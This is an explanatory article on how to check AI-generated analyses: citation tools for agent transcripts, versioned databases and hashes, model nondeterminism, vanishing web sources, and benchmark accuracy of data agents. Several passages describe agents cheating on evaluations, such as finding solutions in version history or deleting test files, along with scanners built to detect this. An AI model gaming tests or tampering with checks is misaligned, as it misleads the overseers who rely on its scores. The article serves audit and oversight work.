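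The explanation takes more work to check. If the percentages are shares of all runs and every time-out is a failure, the newer model, GPT-5.1 Codex, timed out on 20 more runs in every hundred than GPT-5 Codex but passed only 6.5 fewer. It therefore passed a larger share of the runs it finished, provided GPT-5 Codex passed more than about 23% of all its runs. For example, suppose GPT-5 Codex passed 45% of all its runs. It finished 71 in every hundred, so it passed 63% of those. GPT-5.1 Codex would have passed 38.5 of the 51 it finished, or 75%.

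This fits Transluce's conclusion but doesn't prove it. As in the invented example of 200 runs, the tasks that a slow model finishes may be the easier ones. Some time-outs may also not be failures. One row in Harbor's listing appears to show five trials with three time-outs and an average score of 0.60. If each trial scores 0 or 1, three of the five passed, so at least one passed despite timing out. A reader should therefore group the Terminal-Bench runs by time-out and score together before accepting that the time-outs account for the gap.

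Even that table couldn't show what the timed-out runs would have achieved with more time. Finding out requires a rerun with a longer time limit. Buchanan and colleagues did a rerun of this kind, and most of the gap between two harnesses closed. Their result makes Transluce's explanation plausible, but the stored transcripts alone can't confirm it.

### Message numbers as citations

Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that Meridian Labs built with AISI, runs scanners over thousands of transcripts in parallel. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, for signs that a model has identified its task as a test, and for calls to tools that don't exist.

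Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* describes a way to link a model's answer about a transcript to the messages behind it. The software puts a mark such as [M1] or [M2] in front of each message before sending the transcript to the scanning model, and the prompt asks the model to include these marks in its explanation. The software then finds the marks in the response and looks up the stored ID of each cited message. In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's WiFi and the assistant declines. When asked whether the assistant refused, the scanning model answers yes and explains that the refusal is in [M2]. The software saves the answer, the explanation and a reference to the original message.

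A program does the lookup, as with the pointers of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, so the model never has to copy a long ID or quote the text accurately. But the lookup doesn't check whether [M2] contains a refusal. The reference also points to a whole message, which might be hundreds of lines of tool output, whereas Docent's citations can point to a passage.

According to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, the software splits a transcript that is too long for the scanning model into segments and scans each one separately. Message numbering continues across segments, so every message in the run keeps its own number. The software then combines the answers using a rule the user chooses. One such rule counts the whole run as a "yes" if any segment is a "yes". This suits rare events but multiplies false alarms. If a scanner wrongly says "yes" to 2% of segments, it will wrongly flag about 18% of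 runs that have ten segments. Splitting can also cause the scanner to miss evidence that is far apart, such as a promise at the start of a run and a breach of it at the end, because no single call includes both.

For written answers, a model merges the results from the segments by default, so the final text is a summary of summaries, like step 4 in Docent's example.

Inspect Scout also leaves system messages out of the scanner's prompt by default. With that setting, a scanner couldn't confirm that Terminal-Bench's system prompt never mentions a time limit, because the system prompt wouldn't be in its input. Anyone checking a claim that something is missing from a transcript should first find out which parts the model received.

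The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a similar tool to find runs in which a model cheated on a test. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three models review every transcript. Each receives the transcript, the original score, information about the intended solution, and a list of known kinds of cheating with examples of what does and doesn't count. For each kind it detects, the reviewer returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reports a detection if the three models' average confidence is at least 5.

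An average score of 5 can mean that all three reviewers were unsure, or that they gave 9, 5 and 1. Those cases call for different follow-up, so a person checking a detection needs the three separate scores and justifications as well as the average. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how staff looked for transcripts on which the reviewers disagreed and rewrote the rules that had caused the confusion.

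CAISI's experience also shows that the cited message is sometimes not enough to check a claim. Some of its tests ask a model to break into a system and find a hidden string of text, called a flag. Reviewer models often mistook honest solutions for cheating, since test designers hide flags in many places. They became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the designers' own solutions. A person who opens the cited message has the same difficulty, because it shows only that the agent read the flag from a certain file. To tell whether that was the exercise or a way around it, the person also needs the designers' solution, which a message number doesn't lead to.

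Outsiders also need access to the transcripts themselves. CAISI gives the example of SWE-bench, a programming test whose maintainers publish the logs behind its leaderboard results. When people discovered that agents could find solutions in a project's version history, they used the published logs to check how much this had affected the scores.

### Testing whether the cited sentences are enough

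In all three tools, the model that gives the answer also chooses the evidence for it. The software can confirm that a cited message exists, but the model might have cited something irrelevant or left out some of what it relied on. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) proposes testing citations by removing everything except the cited sentences and asking the same model the question again. If the answer changes, the cited sentences were not sufficient.

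In their notation, a model L takes a text T and a question Q and gives an answer A, so L(T, Q) = A. A selection P of sentences from T, kept in their original order, is a "verifiable provenance" if L(P, Q) gives an answer equivalent to A. Answers count as equivalent if they are identical or if a model judges that they mean the same, as with "2012" and "year 2012". The whole text always passes this test but doesn't help a reader, so Lin and colleagues also want P to be small. They call P minimal if removing any one of its sentences changes the answer.

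In one example, journalists using a database of police records want the names of the officers involved in the use of force in more than 3,500 cases, whose files run to over 1.5 million pages. A model can extract a name from a 35-page file in seconds, but the journalists often read the whole file to check that the name is right. A few sentences from the file that are enough for the model to produce the name would give them a place to start.

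The easy way to find the sentences behind an answer is to ask the model for them. Lin and colleagues numbered the sentences in each document and asked three models to list the ones that had contributed to the answer. They tested 500 questions in each of five sets, which covered scientific papers, encyclopedia articles, contracts and medical texts. The listed sentences failed to reproduce the answer in 35% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 26% for GPT-4o and 47% for Gemini 2 Flash. The paper summarizes these failure rates as "roughly half", but only Gemini 2 Flash's rate is close to that. All three models are old, and newer ones may well do better.

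A citation can fail this check even when a human would find it adequate. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence giving a company's number of employees begins with "we". The model needed an earlier mention of Amazon to answer, but readers who knew which report they were looking at didn't need it.

Brute force cannot find a minimal selection of sentences, because a text of n sentences has 2ⁿ possible selections, or about 10³⁰ for 100 sentences. A faster method is to remove one sentence at a time and ask the question again after each removal. On scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word), this took more than two hours per question and cost over 100 times as much as the original answer.

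The system that Lin and colleagues built, called BLIP, first discards large parts of the text and then removes single sentences from what is left. To begin, it divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by how relevant they seem to the question and the answer. It can then search the ranking in two ways:

- **From the top of the ranking.** BLIP asks the question with only the best block, then with the best two, and so on until the original answer returns. If that takes three blocks, the model has read 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 blocks, less than a third of the text. If it takes 15, the model has read 120, which is six times the whole text.
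- **By halving.** BLIP asks the question with the better half of the blocks. If the answer returns, it tries fewer blocks, and if not, it tries more. This means reading roughly 19 to 67 blocks in total, depending on where the search ends.

Starting from the top takes less work than halving when the evidence is in the first few blocks, but more when it's spread out. With 20 blocks, the two take about the same amount of work when the answer needs eight or nine. BLIP therefore starts from the top and switches to halving if the answer hasn't returned by then.

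In the second phase, BLIP works backwards through the remaining sentences. It deletes the last one and reruns the question. If the answer stays the same, BLIP keeps the deletion and tries deleting the next two together, then four, then eight. When a deletion changes the answer, BLIP restores those sentences and goes back to deleting one at a time. It repeats the pass until it can't remove anything else. Working from the end saves money because successive prompts begin with the same text, and providers charge less for text that a model has just processed.

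With the settings that Lin and colleagues recommend, the final selection was 3% to 11% of the text, depending on the set of questions. Finding it cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the original answer and took 4 to 10 seconds, not counting some of the preparation for the ranking, so applying BLIP to every answer would slightly more than double the bill. Lin and colleagues didn't test BLIP on agent transcripts. Their documents averaged at most about 10,000 tokens, apart from two sets of tables with 64,000, and the transcript of a run with thousands of steps can be much longer. Much of a transcript is also code and tool output, which doesn't divide neatly into sentences.

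Lin and colleagues report that BLIP's selections reproduce the answer 100% of the time. This follows from the design, because BLIP keeps a deletion only if the answer stays the same. Their tests on tables are better evidence, since they knew which rows each answer depended on. BLIP's selection always included all of those rows, and for 96% to 100% of the questions it included no others. When the models chose the rows themselves, they chose exactly the right ones for 58% to 83% of the questions.

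Eight people also rated how useful the passages BLIP selected were for judging an answer. The average was 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for passages found by similarity search. This result is encouraging but tentative, because the test had so few raters and only four documents.

### Why a reproduced answer can still be false

If the model misread the full text, BLIP looks for the sentences that lead it to the same misreading. This could happen with the police records, where one selection was a line that named an officer as "involved" and "reporting". The people who checked it couldn't tell whether he had used force or only written the report. If a model takes "involved" to mean that he used force, it will make the same mistake with that line as with the full 35 pages.

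A selection of text can also lead the model to the same answer by coincidence. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking what year a scientific paper came out. The date on the paper is good evidence, but the reference list may contain another work from the same year, and that entry alone can lead the model to the same answer. Both selections pass the test, and only a person can tell that one is about a different paper. BLIP can therefore search for up to five separate selections, so the user can continue until one is convincing. Finding more selections raises the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of the original answer.

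For some questions, the smallest selection that reproduces the answer is almost meaningless. For example, if a model averages the numbers 1 to 5, the number 3 alone gives the same result. Lin and colleagues therefore limit their claims to questions that ask for something in the text, including simple counts and sums of positive numbers. They exclude most questions that involve averages or negation.

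That exclusion matters for transcripts because many findings about agents are negative: the agent never ran the tests, or never told the user about an error. No passage shows that something didn't happen. If a model is given one unrelated message and asked whether the agent ran the tests, it will probably answer "no", as it would for the full transcript. The message then counts as minimal, verifiable provenance, although it proves nothing. To check such a claim, a person has to search the whole transcript, for example for every command that could have started a test. A query can do part of this search if the commands follow a known pattern.

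Requiring a small selection also removes context. Suppose an agent deletes a test file in message 40 and restores it in message 52, and a scanner reports that the agent tampered with the tests. If the scanning model overlooked message 52 in the full transcript, removing that message won't change its answer, so BLIP will discard it and present message 40 as sufficient. The citation is real and reproduces the answer every time, but it omits the message that would change a reader's mind. A reader can find that message only by opening the full run and following what happened to the file after message 40.

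## What has to be kept so that a check can be repeated later?

Rerunning an evidence query tests a figure only if the database still holds the data the model used. Databases change often, partly because people enter records late and correct mistakes. The invented table below lists a shop's September orders. A branch sends in order 4 on 6 October, and someone corrects the amount of order 2 on 8 October.

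| Order | Date of sale | Amount on 1 October | Amount on 10 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 September | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 11 September | 250 | 150 |
| 3 | 24 September | 350 | 350 |
| 4 | 29 September | not yet entered | 200 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 1,100 |

On 1 October, a model correctly writes "September sales were 1,000". A reader who reruns the query on 10 October gets 1,100 and has good reason to think the model made a mistake. Restricting the query to September still gives 1,100, because order 4 has a September date.

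A change like this can also keep a false claim from being caught. If the model had written 1,200, the reader would still get 1,100, but the shop could say the difference came from the change in the data, and nobody could show otherwise. If the model had written 1,100 by mistake, the rerun would even seem to confirm it.

Sometimes the AI-written sentence also changes, as it can with Tableau's assistant, and two colleagues end up arguing about different texts. The assistant's answers also depend on the dashboard's filters, which the software captures when the user submits a question. Checking such an answer later requires the text, the time, the filter settings and the data.

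### Citing data that change

DataCite's *Citation of dynamic datasets* describes several ways to cite data that change, one of which is to cite the live dataset with the date of access. DataCite warns that a reader who follows such a citation won't find the data as cited. The reader can tell from the access date that the data may have changed, but not how.

A citation to a snapshot points to a fixed copy of the data. For the shop, this would be a small file with the three orders as they stood on 1 October. Snapshots are simple, but a dashboard with hundreds of figures and a daily refresh would need a new set of largely overlapping files every day.

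The Research Data Alliance, an international organisation for data sharing, recommends keeping the history in the database itself. Rauber and Parsons (2025), in *Precise, Actionable Reference to Dynamic Data*, set out its current recommendations, which revise a version from 2015. The database keeps every version of each record, and the system stores each cited query with the time it ran. Rauber, Gößwein and colleagues (2021), in *Precisely and Persistently Identifying and Citing Arbitrary Subsets of Dynamic Data*, describe how to do this with two extra columns:

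| Order | Date of sale | Amount | Added | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 September | 400 | 3 September | |
| 2 | 11 September | 250 | 11 September | 8 October |
| 2 | 11 September | 150 | 8 October | |
| 3 | 24 September | 350 | 24 September | |
| 4 | 29 September | 200 | 6 October | |

Nobody overwrites a row. To correct order 2, the system marks the old row as deleted on 8 October and adds a new one. The following query then fetches the September orders as they stood at nine in the morning on 1 October:

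```sql
SELECT order_id, amount
FROM sales
WHERE sale_date BETWEEN '2026-09-01' AND '2026-09-30'
  AND added <= '2026-10-01 09:00'
  AND (deleted IS NULL OR deleted > '2026-10-01 09:00')
ORDER BY order_id;
```

The system stores the query, its time and a checksum, which is a short code computed from the rows it returned. It also gives the query a persistent identifier, such as a DOI, for the report to print beside the figure. A reader who doubts the figure a year later can check it as follows:

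1. The reader follows the identifier to a page that describes the data and explains how to get access.
2. The system reruns the query as of 1 October and returns orders 1, 2 and 3, with order 2 at 250.
3. The system computes the checksum again and compares it with the stored one. If they match, these are the rows the model received.
4. The reader adds up the amounts and gets 1,000, so the claim was correct when the model wrote it.
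5. The reader can also run the query on the current data, which gives 1,100. Some systems may list the differences too, in this case a corrected order and a late one.

The last line of the query matters because a database may return the same rows in a different order next time, which would change the checksum. Rauber and Parsons also advise leaving averages and similar calculations out of the stored query, since their last digits can depend on the software. The query then fetches the rows, and a separate step computes the figure. If an evidence query returns a finished average instead, it might fail an exact comparison after a software upgrade even though the data hasn't changed.

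The stored queries have to stay with the database. If the shop moves to new software, its staff must convert the queries along with the data and test that they still return the same rows. A query that exists only in an old report will probably stop working.

Rauber and Parsons say that data archives may keep exported copies as an extra precaution but must not use them in place of this method. That is reasonable for an archive, and Rauber and colleagues list eight organisations, mostly in the sciences, that have adopted at least part of the method. But a company whose database has kept no history can't reconstruct last month's data. Until the database starts keeping a history, the company should save the rows behind each published figure in a file.

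### What a hash proves

The checksum in step 3 is usually a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from some content. A hash made with the common SHA-256 method has 64 characters whether the content is one row or a million. Changing a single digit of the content gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A file whose hash matches the one recorded on 1 October is therefore the same file.

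*Evidence Records for Public-Record Changes* (2026) describes a published dataset that has one identifier that always leads to the current version and a separate one for each version, so a report with exact counts can cite the version it used. A list in the package gives the SHA-256 hash of every file, and a reader can check all the files offline with one command.

A matching hash doesn't show that the content was right or that it is current. If a clerk typed 400 for an order of 40, the table's hash will still match. In the dataset just described, a cached copy of an old record can have every byte correct but contain outdated information about whether a newer version exists.

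A hash reveals tampering only if the person who changes the file can't also replace the hash, so it's safer to print the hash in the published report or give it to someone else. RAND's *Data Provenance* repeats advice to use hashes to check integrity, digital signatures to authenticate data and several sources to validate it.

Docent, the transcript-analysis tool, uses "content-addressed" steps, each identified by a hash of its inputs and configuration. When a user reruns a script, Docent returns the stored results of every unchanged step without running the model again. If the user changes an input or setting, such as which metadata the model receives, the step gets a different hash and the old results no longer apply. A reader can therefore be fairly sure that a table of results came from the prompt and settings displayed above it.

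A rerun reads the labels from storage, so it will return the same ones even if they are wrong. Testing whether the judgement is stable requires a new call to a model.

Repeating an analysis requires both the script and the list of transcript IDs that its query returned. The example plan from Transluce starts by taking the first 100 transcripts in order of ID. If someone later adds runs to the collection, the same query may select a different 100.

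### Records of a model's reading

A query that runs twice on the same rows should return the same result. A model that reads the same transcript twice may give two different answers, so its step needs a fuller record:

| What to keep | What it should include | Why a checker needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The exact text sent to the model | The software may have left out metadata, system messages or part of the transcript |
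| Prompt | The full wording, with definitions and examples | A small change in the definition of "failure" can change the count |
| Model | The dated version, and any fingerprint the provider returns | The same name can refer to different models over time |
| Settings | Temperature, seed, length limits and required answer format | They affect which answer the model gives |
| Output | The complete response for every record | Nobody may be able to produce it again |

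Some of the variation in a model's answers is deliberate. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and at any temperature above zero the software picks among them partly at random. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that the same prompt can still produce different text depending on whether the server processes it alone or with other requests.

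The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the last digit. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers group requests from many users into batches, and the batch's size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which draws on work at Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but users don't control which batch their request joins. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

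This matters most for borderline judgements. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities varied between runs on several kinds of chip. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A scanner will probably label an obvious refusal the same way every time, but might switch between "minor" and "clear" for a brief tool error.

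Totals can hide such switches. Suppose a scanner labels 200 transcripts, of which 180 are clear cases and 20 are so close that the model is equally likely to label them "yes" or "no". A second run would change about ten of those 20 labels. Because the changes go in both directions, the total would typically move by only two or three, or little more than one percentage point. A reader who compared only the totals would think the result had been reproduced almost exactly, and would have to compare the labels transcript by transcript to find the ten or so disagreements.

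The model itself can also change. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may put a new version behind an unchanged name without telling users. A hash of the model's name alone would stay the same. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with its answers, which can show users that something changed but doesn't restore the old model.

*Stochastic CHAOS* also describes systems that produce identical output regardless of the batch. These help people who run their own models, but customers of a commercial service depend on what the provider offers. The stored output is therefore the most important item in the table. With the output and the input, a person can still judge whether the original answer was right, even if the model no longer exists.

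### Web pages that vanish

Many generated summaries cite web pages, which their owners can change or delete. In 2024, the Pew Research Center published a study of 5.4 million web addresses from 2013 to 2023. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) looks up the same addresses in the Wayback Machine, its public collection of saved pages. About 26% of the addresses were dead. The Wayback Machine had copies for 16% of the total, so about one in ten had neither a working page nor a saved copy. Another 18% still worked but had no saved copy. Older addresses were more often dead. Of those from 2013, 38% were dead and the archive had copies of about 15%.

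These figures are probably too favourable. A page counts as alive if the server returns a success code, even if the page contains only an error message. The most recent addresses in Pew's sample also came from a collection that the Wayback Machine has since copied, so nearly all of the dead ones appear to have archived copies.

Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, measured how many cited sources a program could still check about three years later. The test used 6,156 pairs of a claim and a web source from ExpertQA, a set of AI-written answers with sources. Experts had judged that each source at least partly supported its claim, so links that never worked play no part here. In October 2026, a simple program tried to fetch each page:

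| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The page was live and had usable content | 40.5% |
| The server refused or the request failed | 36.4% |
| The server reported success but sent no usable content | 12.2% |
| The page was dead | 11.0% |

So refusals and failed requests were a bigger obstacle than dead pages. A person may be able to open some pages that a program can't. Across Zhang's whole sample of websites, a full browser got a response for 43.5% of the pages that had blocked the simple program, though the response was not always the page itself. All requests came from one location, and requests from another might be blocked less often.

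Zhang also measured how often a page was still live but no longer supported the claim. The rate was 5.8% excluding unusable responses, and 21.9% when every "success" response was treated as the cited page, because a notice asking visitors to prove they are human doesn't support the claim. An automated checker that doesn't exclude unusable responses will report many correct citations as false. Both rates are approximate because a model judged whether the pages supported the claims.

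*Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) cites 2016 research in which more than 75% of web references in scholarly work led to content that had changed since the citation. That figure is much higher than Zhang's, but it includes any change in the content, while Zhang counted only changes that removed the support for a claim.

An archived copy can show what a page contained on a given day, but it may be incomplete. *PixelConfig* (2026) compared live websites with their latest Wayback Machine copies, looking for a piece of tracking code. About 51% of the installations on popular sites and 40% of those on health sites were missing from the copies. Invisible code is harder to save than text, so these rates don't apply to ordinary articles. But 12 of the 80 failures were copies that contained only an error message or the archive's own toolbar, which would be useless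 for checking any claim.

News publishers are also restricting the Internet Archive because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from it. The Nieman Journalism Lab counted more than 340 local news sites that do so, according to heise online's *Fighting AI training*. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) names *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* among the larger publishers doing this. Even existing copies can be hard to open, because the archive's defences against automated traffic sometimes block real readers, according to the Internet Archive's *An Update on Wayback Machine Access* (2026).

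The safest time to save a page is when the model cites it. The Robust Links method archives the page at that moment and gives the reader both the live link and the archived one. If the archive can't save a page, the system that fetched it can keep the text it gave the model, along with the address, the time and a hash. This saved text is also better evidence of what the model received, because a public archive may have saved the page on a different day or been served a different version.

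### Data that nobody may publish

Some data can't be shared with every reader. Sales records name customers, company files contain trade secrets, and a transcript in which an agent breaks into a test system may include instructions that would work on a real one. Copyright can also limit sharing. Zhang plans to release the addresses, labels and code from the web study, but is keeping the page contents for audit only. Outsiders will be able to recompute the percentages from the labels, but to check a label they would need the page, which may have changed by then.

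A recheck is limited when the original data isn't available. Pew shared its web addresses with the Internet Archive, but usage policies prevented it from sharing its collection of tweets, so the recheck leaves them out. The Internet Archive also hasn't obtained the data from an earlier study of links in *The New York Times*, so it built its own sample from pages already in the Wayback Machine. In that sample, 40% of the links were dead, and the Archive found saved copies for 96% of those. It acknowledges that links on archived pages are more likely to have been archived too, so this result is weak evidence about the original study.

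One partial remedy is controlled access, which lets approved people, but not the public, run the stored query. Rauber and Parsons allow the public page behind an identifier to state who may have access while withholding the query and its exact time. The record should also include whose account produced the answer, because permissions can affect it. Tableau's assistant, for example, samples the values in a data source under the user's own credentials, so two people with different permissions could get different answers to the same question.

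Another remedy is to publish a redacted extract. For the shop, a list of order numbers, dates and amounts is enough to check the total without naming any customer. Redaction works less well for transcripts, because a removed passage might contradict the finding. It helps if someone other than the report's author chooses which transcripts to publish, or draws them at random. Replacing names with their hashes is not safe redaction, because anyone with a list of likely customers can hash each name and look for a match.

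If nothing can be published, an outside auditor can examine the full data and report whether the claims hold. Readers then have to trust the auditor, but a hash can reduce how much. If the shop prints the hash of its data in the original report, the auditor can later recompute it and confirm that these are the data behind the report, not a corrected set prepared for the audit. The auditor can't tell from the hash whether the shop left out some orders before computing it.

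The law sometimes requires records to be deleted. If the customer who placed order 3 has the record erased, the query for 1 October returns 650 instead of 1,000, and the checksum no longer matches. The mismatch shows that the rows have changed since the citation, so the lower total isn't evidence against the claim. But the checksum can't restore the missing 350, so nobody can now check the original total unless an auditor confirmed it before the deletion.

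## How often do models get the analysis itself wrong?

A reader can recheck any figure in a report if the query, the data and the model's output are all saved. Whether that is worth the time depends on how often the figures are wrong. Researchers estimate this by testing models on questions with known answers. Good models now get most simple questions right, but the best ones still fail about a third of tasks that combine several sources.

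### Thirty-five questions about census data

Mathematica, a US policy research organisation, tested models on work that resembles ordinary government analysis. *Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026) describes the test, which had 35 questions about the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. The models worked from the survey's public file of individual records. A descriptive question might be what share of a state's adults have health insurance, and a causal one might be how much a policy changed their earnings. Mathematica had a validated answer to each question.

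Each model worked under two conditions. In one, it could only reason, with no data and no way to run code. In the other, it wrote Python code, ran it on the real data and could revise it after seeing the output.

A model without the data can only guess or remember, so Dotter and Shao used the first condition mainly to check for leakage. If the model gives the right figure, that figure was probably in its training data, and a right answer in the second condition would prove little. The reasoning-only answers had large errors. Another article called *Trusting your LLM* (Nigenda, Dotter and Burns, 2026) adds that these errors were often big enough to change a decision-maker's conclusions. Asking a chatbot for a census figure without giving it the data is equivalent to the first condition.

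The descriptive questions also test whether a model uses survey weights. A survey doesn't reach all kinds of people equally often, because its designers sample some areas more heavily and some people don't reply. The published file therefore gives each respondent a weight, which is roughly the number of people in the population that the respondent stands for. To estimate a share, an analyst adds up the weights of the respondents who have some property and divides by the sum of all the weights:

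share = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of respondent i, and yᵢ is 1 if that respondent has the property and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a survey interviews 400 adults in a region's towns and 400 in its countryside, although four-fifths of the adults live in towns. These numbers are invented:

| | Towns | Countryside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Respondents | 400 | 400 | 800 |
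| Weight of each respondent | 200 | 50 | |
| Respondents without internet | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Adults they stand for | 8,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |

The correct estimate is that 16% of adults have no internet. A model that ignores the weights divides 200 by 800 and reports 25%. The code runs without an error, and 25% is believable. The mistake is much easier to see in a total, since 200 is implausibly few adults without internet for the whole region.

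When the models could run code, their accuracy on the descriptive questions ranged from 75% to 92%, so even the best model got about one in twelve wrong. Accuracy varied more on the causal questions, although ChatGPT 5.1 answered all of them correctly. It got some of the population estimates wrong, which is surprising because Nigenda and colleagues describe the causal tasks as often more complex.

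The test is too small to show small differences in accuracy. If 20 of the 35 questions were causal, for example, a model that gets 5% of such questions wrong would have a 36% chance of answering all 20 correctly. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-5.1 with newer models since the test, so a repeat today might well give higher scores.

Bad documentation made every model worse. Nigenda and colleagues mention poorly labelled variables and ambiguous descriptions of the data. The census file is well documented, but the weight is in a column named PWGTP, and a model that didn't know what this meant would have little reason to use it. Many company databases have columns like this with no documentation.

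### Tasks that take several steps

Most business questions require more than one table. *DABstep*, a set of about 450 questions from the payments company Adyen and the AI company Hugging Face, tests whether agents can cross-reference several sources and work through a series of steps. When it came out in June 2025, the best agent got 14.55% of the hardest tasks right.

That score is out of date, but newer ones are hard to verify. According to Adyen/Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard*, the organisers used to validate results that ranked in the top ten. By August 2026 they had closed the validated list to new entries and announced a second version of the test. Teams can still submit answers and receive a score, but nobody confirms how their agents got it.

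Newer tests give a better idea of what agents can do. In March 2026, Ma and colleagues published a test of 104 questions covering 17 datasets and four database systems. The best agent answered 57% correctly on its first attempt. Husain (2026) explains in *Evals for Data Agents* that the tasks are hard because each one spreads its data over at least two database systems, which may store the same customer's ID differently, and because some of the needed values are in free text.

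*DataSpace* (Li, Liang and colleagues, August 2026) has 410 tasks whose data include spreadsheets, databases, long documents and videos, in Chinese and English. One task is to find which investment funds beat their category's benchmark and also triggered an alert. The alert rule is in a video, the benchmarks are in a long PDF, and the funds' daily values are in a database. Li and colleagues tested six recent models and five harnesses. The best accuracy was 66.34%, or 272 of the 410 tasks.

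In this test, an agent has to return a complete table, and a single missing or extra row makes the answer wrong, even if the table has thousands of rows. The 138 failed tasks therefore don't mean that a third of all the figures were wrong. The failure rate is about right for someone who needs a full list of the funds that triggered an alert, but it overstates the risk of error for a reader who needs one number from the table.

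With the same model, the best and worst harnesses differed by 15.36 points, or about 63 tasks. A vendor's advertised score for a model therefore doesn't show how well the model will do inside a customer's own software. All six models were less accurate on tasks that required joining tables or reading evidence from documents and videos.

These three tests used different tasks, so their results don't form a trend from 14.55% to 66.34%. The tests also aren't fully realistic. Li and colleagues built their tasks from existing questions about finance and hospital records, each with a working query. They used a language model to turn some of the tables into documents, then ran each query on the new data to get the answer. Eleven experts then reviewed and repaired the tasks. Real company documents are probably messier, but a real analyst can ask a colleague what a column means.

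Some agents run the same analysis several times and look for agreement, but agreement doesn't guarantee that they have found all the relevant data. *A Design Space for Data Agents* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines this approach in the ten best entries to KDD Cup 2026, a competition that used the *DataSpace* test. The winning agent votes five times on which tables it needs. In 5 of the 33 tasks that could be examined this way, its selection omitted a table on a reference list, and in two of those cases the omitted table got no votes in any round. The list came from programs that a model had written, so it may not be exactly right, and the agent could still open the omitted tables later.

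The runner-up aims for four answers that agree. It extracts tables from documents once and reuses them for each attempt, which saves time. If the extraction introduces a wrong number, all four answers will contain the mistake, and their agreement will make the wrong answer look more reliable.

### Repeating an analysis from its description

A company with a new question has no answer key like a benchmark's to check a model's analysis against. It could instead give the model's description of its method to a second model and see whether the second model gets the same result. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AIRepr*, tested how well this check can replace an answer key.

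The procedure has four steps:

1. A model called the analyst receives a question and the data. It writes a workflow, which describes the steps of the analysis, and then the code and a conclusion.
2. A model called the inspector receives the workflow and a little context, such as the names of the data files. It doesn't see the original code.
3. The inspector writes its own code from the workflow.
4. If the two programs give the same result, the workflow counts as reproducible.

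Zeng and colleagues tested all 15 pairings of five analyst models and three inspectors on 1,032 tasks from three existing benchmarks. The analysts were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have replaced all of them, so the error rates are out of date. The relationship between reproducibility and accuracy is more likely to still hold.

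Reproducible analyses were correct 64.4% of the time, compared with 53.5% for those that weren't reproducible. Reproducing an analysis therefore gives some evidence that it is right, but not strong evidence.

The gap is small because the inspector mainly tests whether the description matches the code. In the survey example, a workflow might read "divide the respondents without internet by all respondents", which is a complete and accurate description of a wrong method. The inspector would follow it, get 25% and confirm the result. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the two models can be wrong in the same way, and they intend a human to review the workflow as well.

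A correct analysis can also fail the test. On StatQA, the easiest of the three benchmarks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate analyst, at 80.56%, but its work was the least reproducible. Its workflows often omitted steps that its code performed.

Missing steps or details accounted for about half of the irreproducible workflows. In another third, the workflow described a step differently from the code, for example by naming a different statistical test. The remaining 17% contained steps or assumptions that were not in the code. The last two kinds of error are worse for readers, who may approve a sound method in the description when the code used a different one.

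Zeng and colleagues also told the analysts to write workflows that a person could replicate without seeing anything else. On QRData, a benchmark of 393 usable questions, this raised o3-mini's accuracy from 58.52% to 62.09%, a gain of 14 questions. Some of that gain could be chance, but the instruction takes almost no effort to add.

The models were far less accurate on harder tasks, averaging 75.91% on StatQA but 28.72% on DiscoveryBench, which takes its problems from real scientific research. Two experienced human analysts split the 239 DiscoveryBench tasks between them, spent about an hour on each, and got 66.53% right. Working alone, they did much better than the models of the time, but about a third of their answers still differed from the answer key.

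An answer that doesn't match the key isn't always wrong, because a research question can have several defensible answers and the key contains only one. Keys can also be faulty. Zeng and colleagues removed 18 questions from QRData because they asked which of two things caused the other but named the same thing twice.

### Failures in long answers

Many questions that people ask analysts have no single right answer. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) studied 198 such questions in February 2026, all of which users had asked a cryptocurrency assistant. A typical question was "Which altcoins are breaking all-time highs this week?" (Altcoins are cryptocurrencies other than Bitcoin.) Five models answered each question using web search and market databases.

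Fabricated claims were rare. The researchers had a model split each answer into single claims and look for evidence for each one in what the tools had returned. It found no evidence for 5.49% of the claims by GPT OSS 120B, and for between 1.22% and 1.76% of the claims by the other four models. But the risk of at least one fabrication grows with the number of claims in an answer. At GPT-5.2's rate of 1.55%, an answer with 50 claims would have about a 54% chance of containing at least one, if each claim carried the same risk independently.

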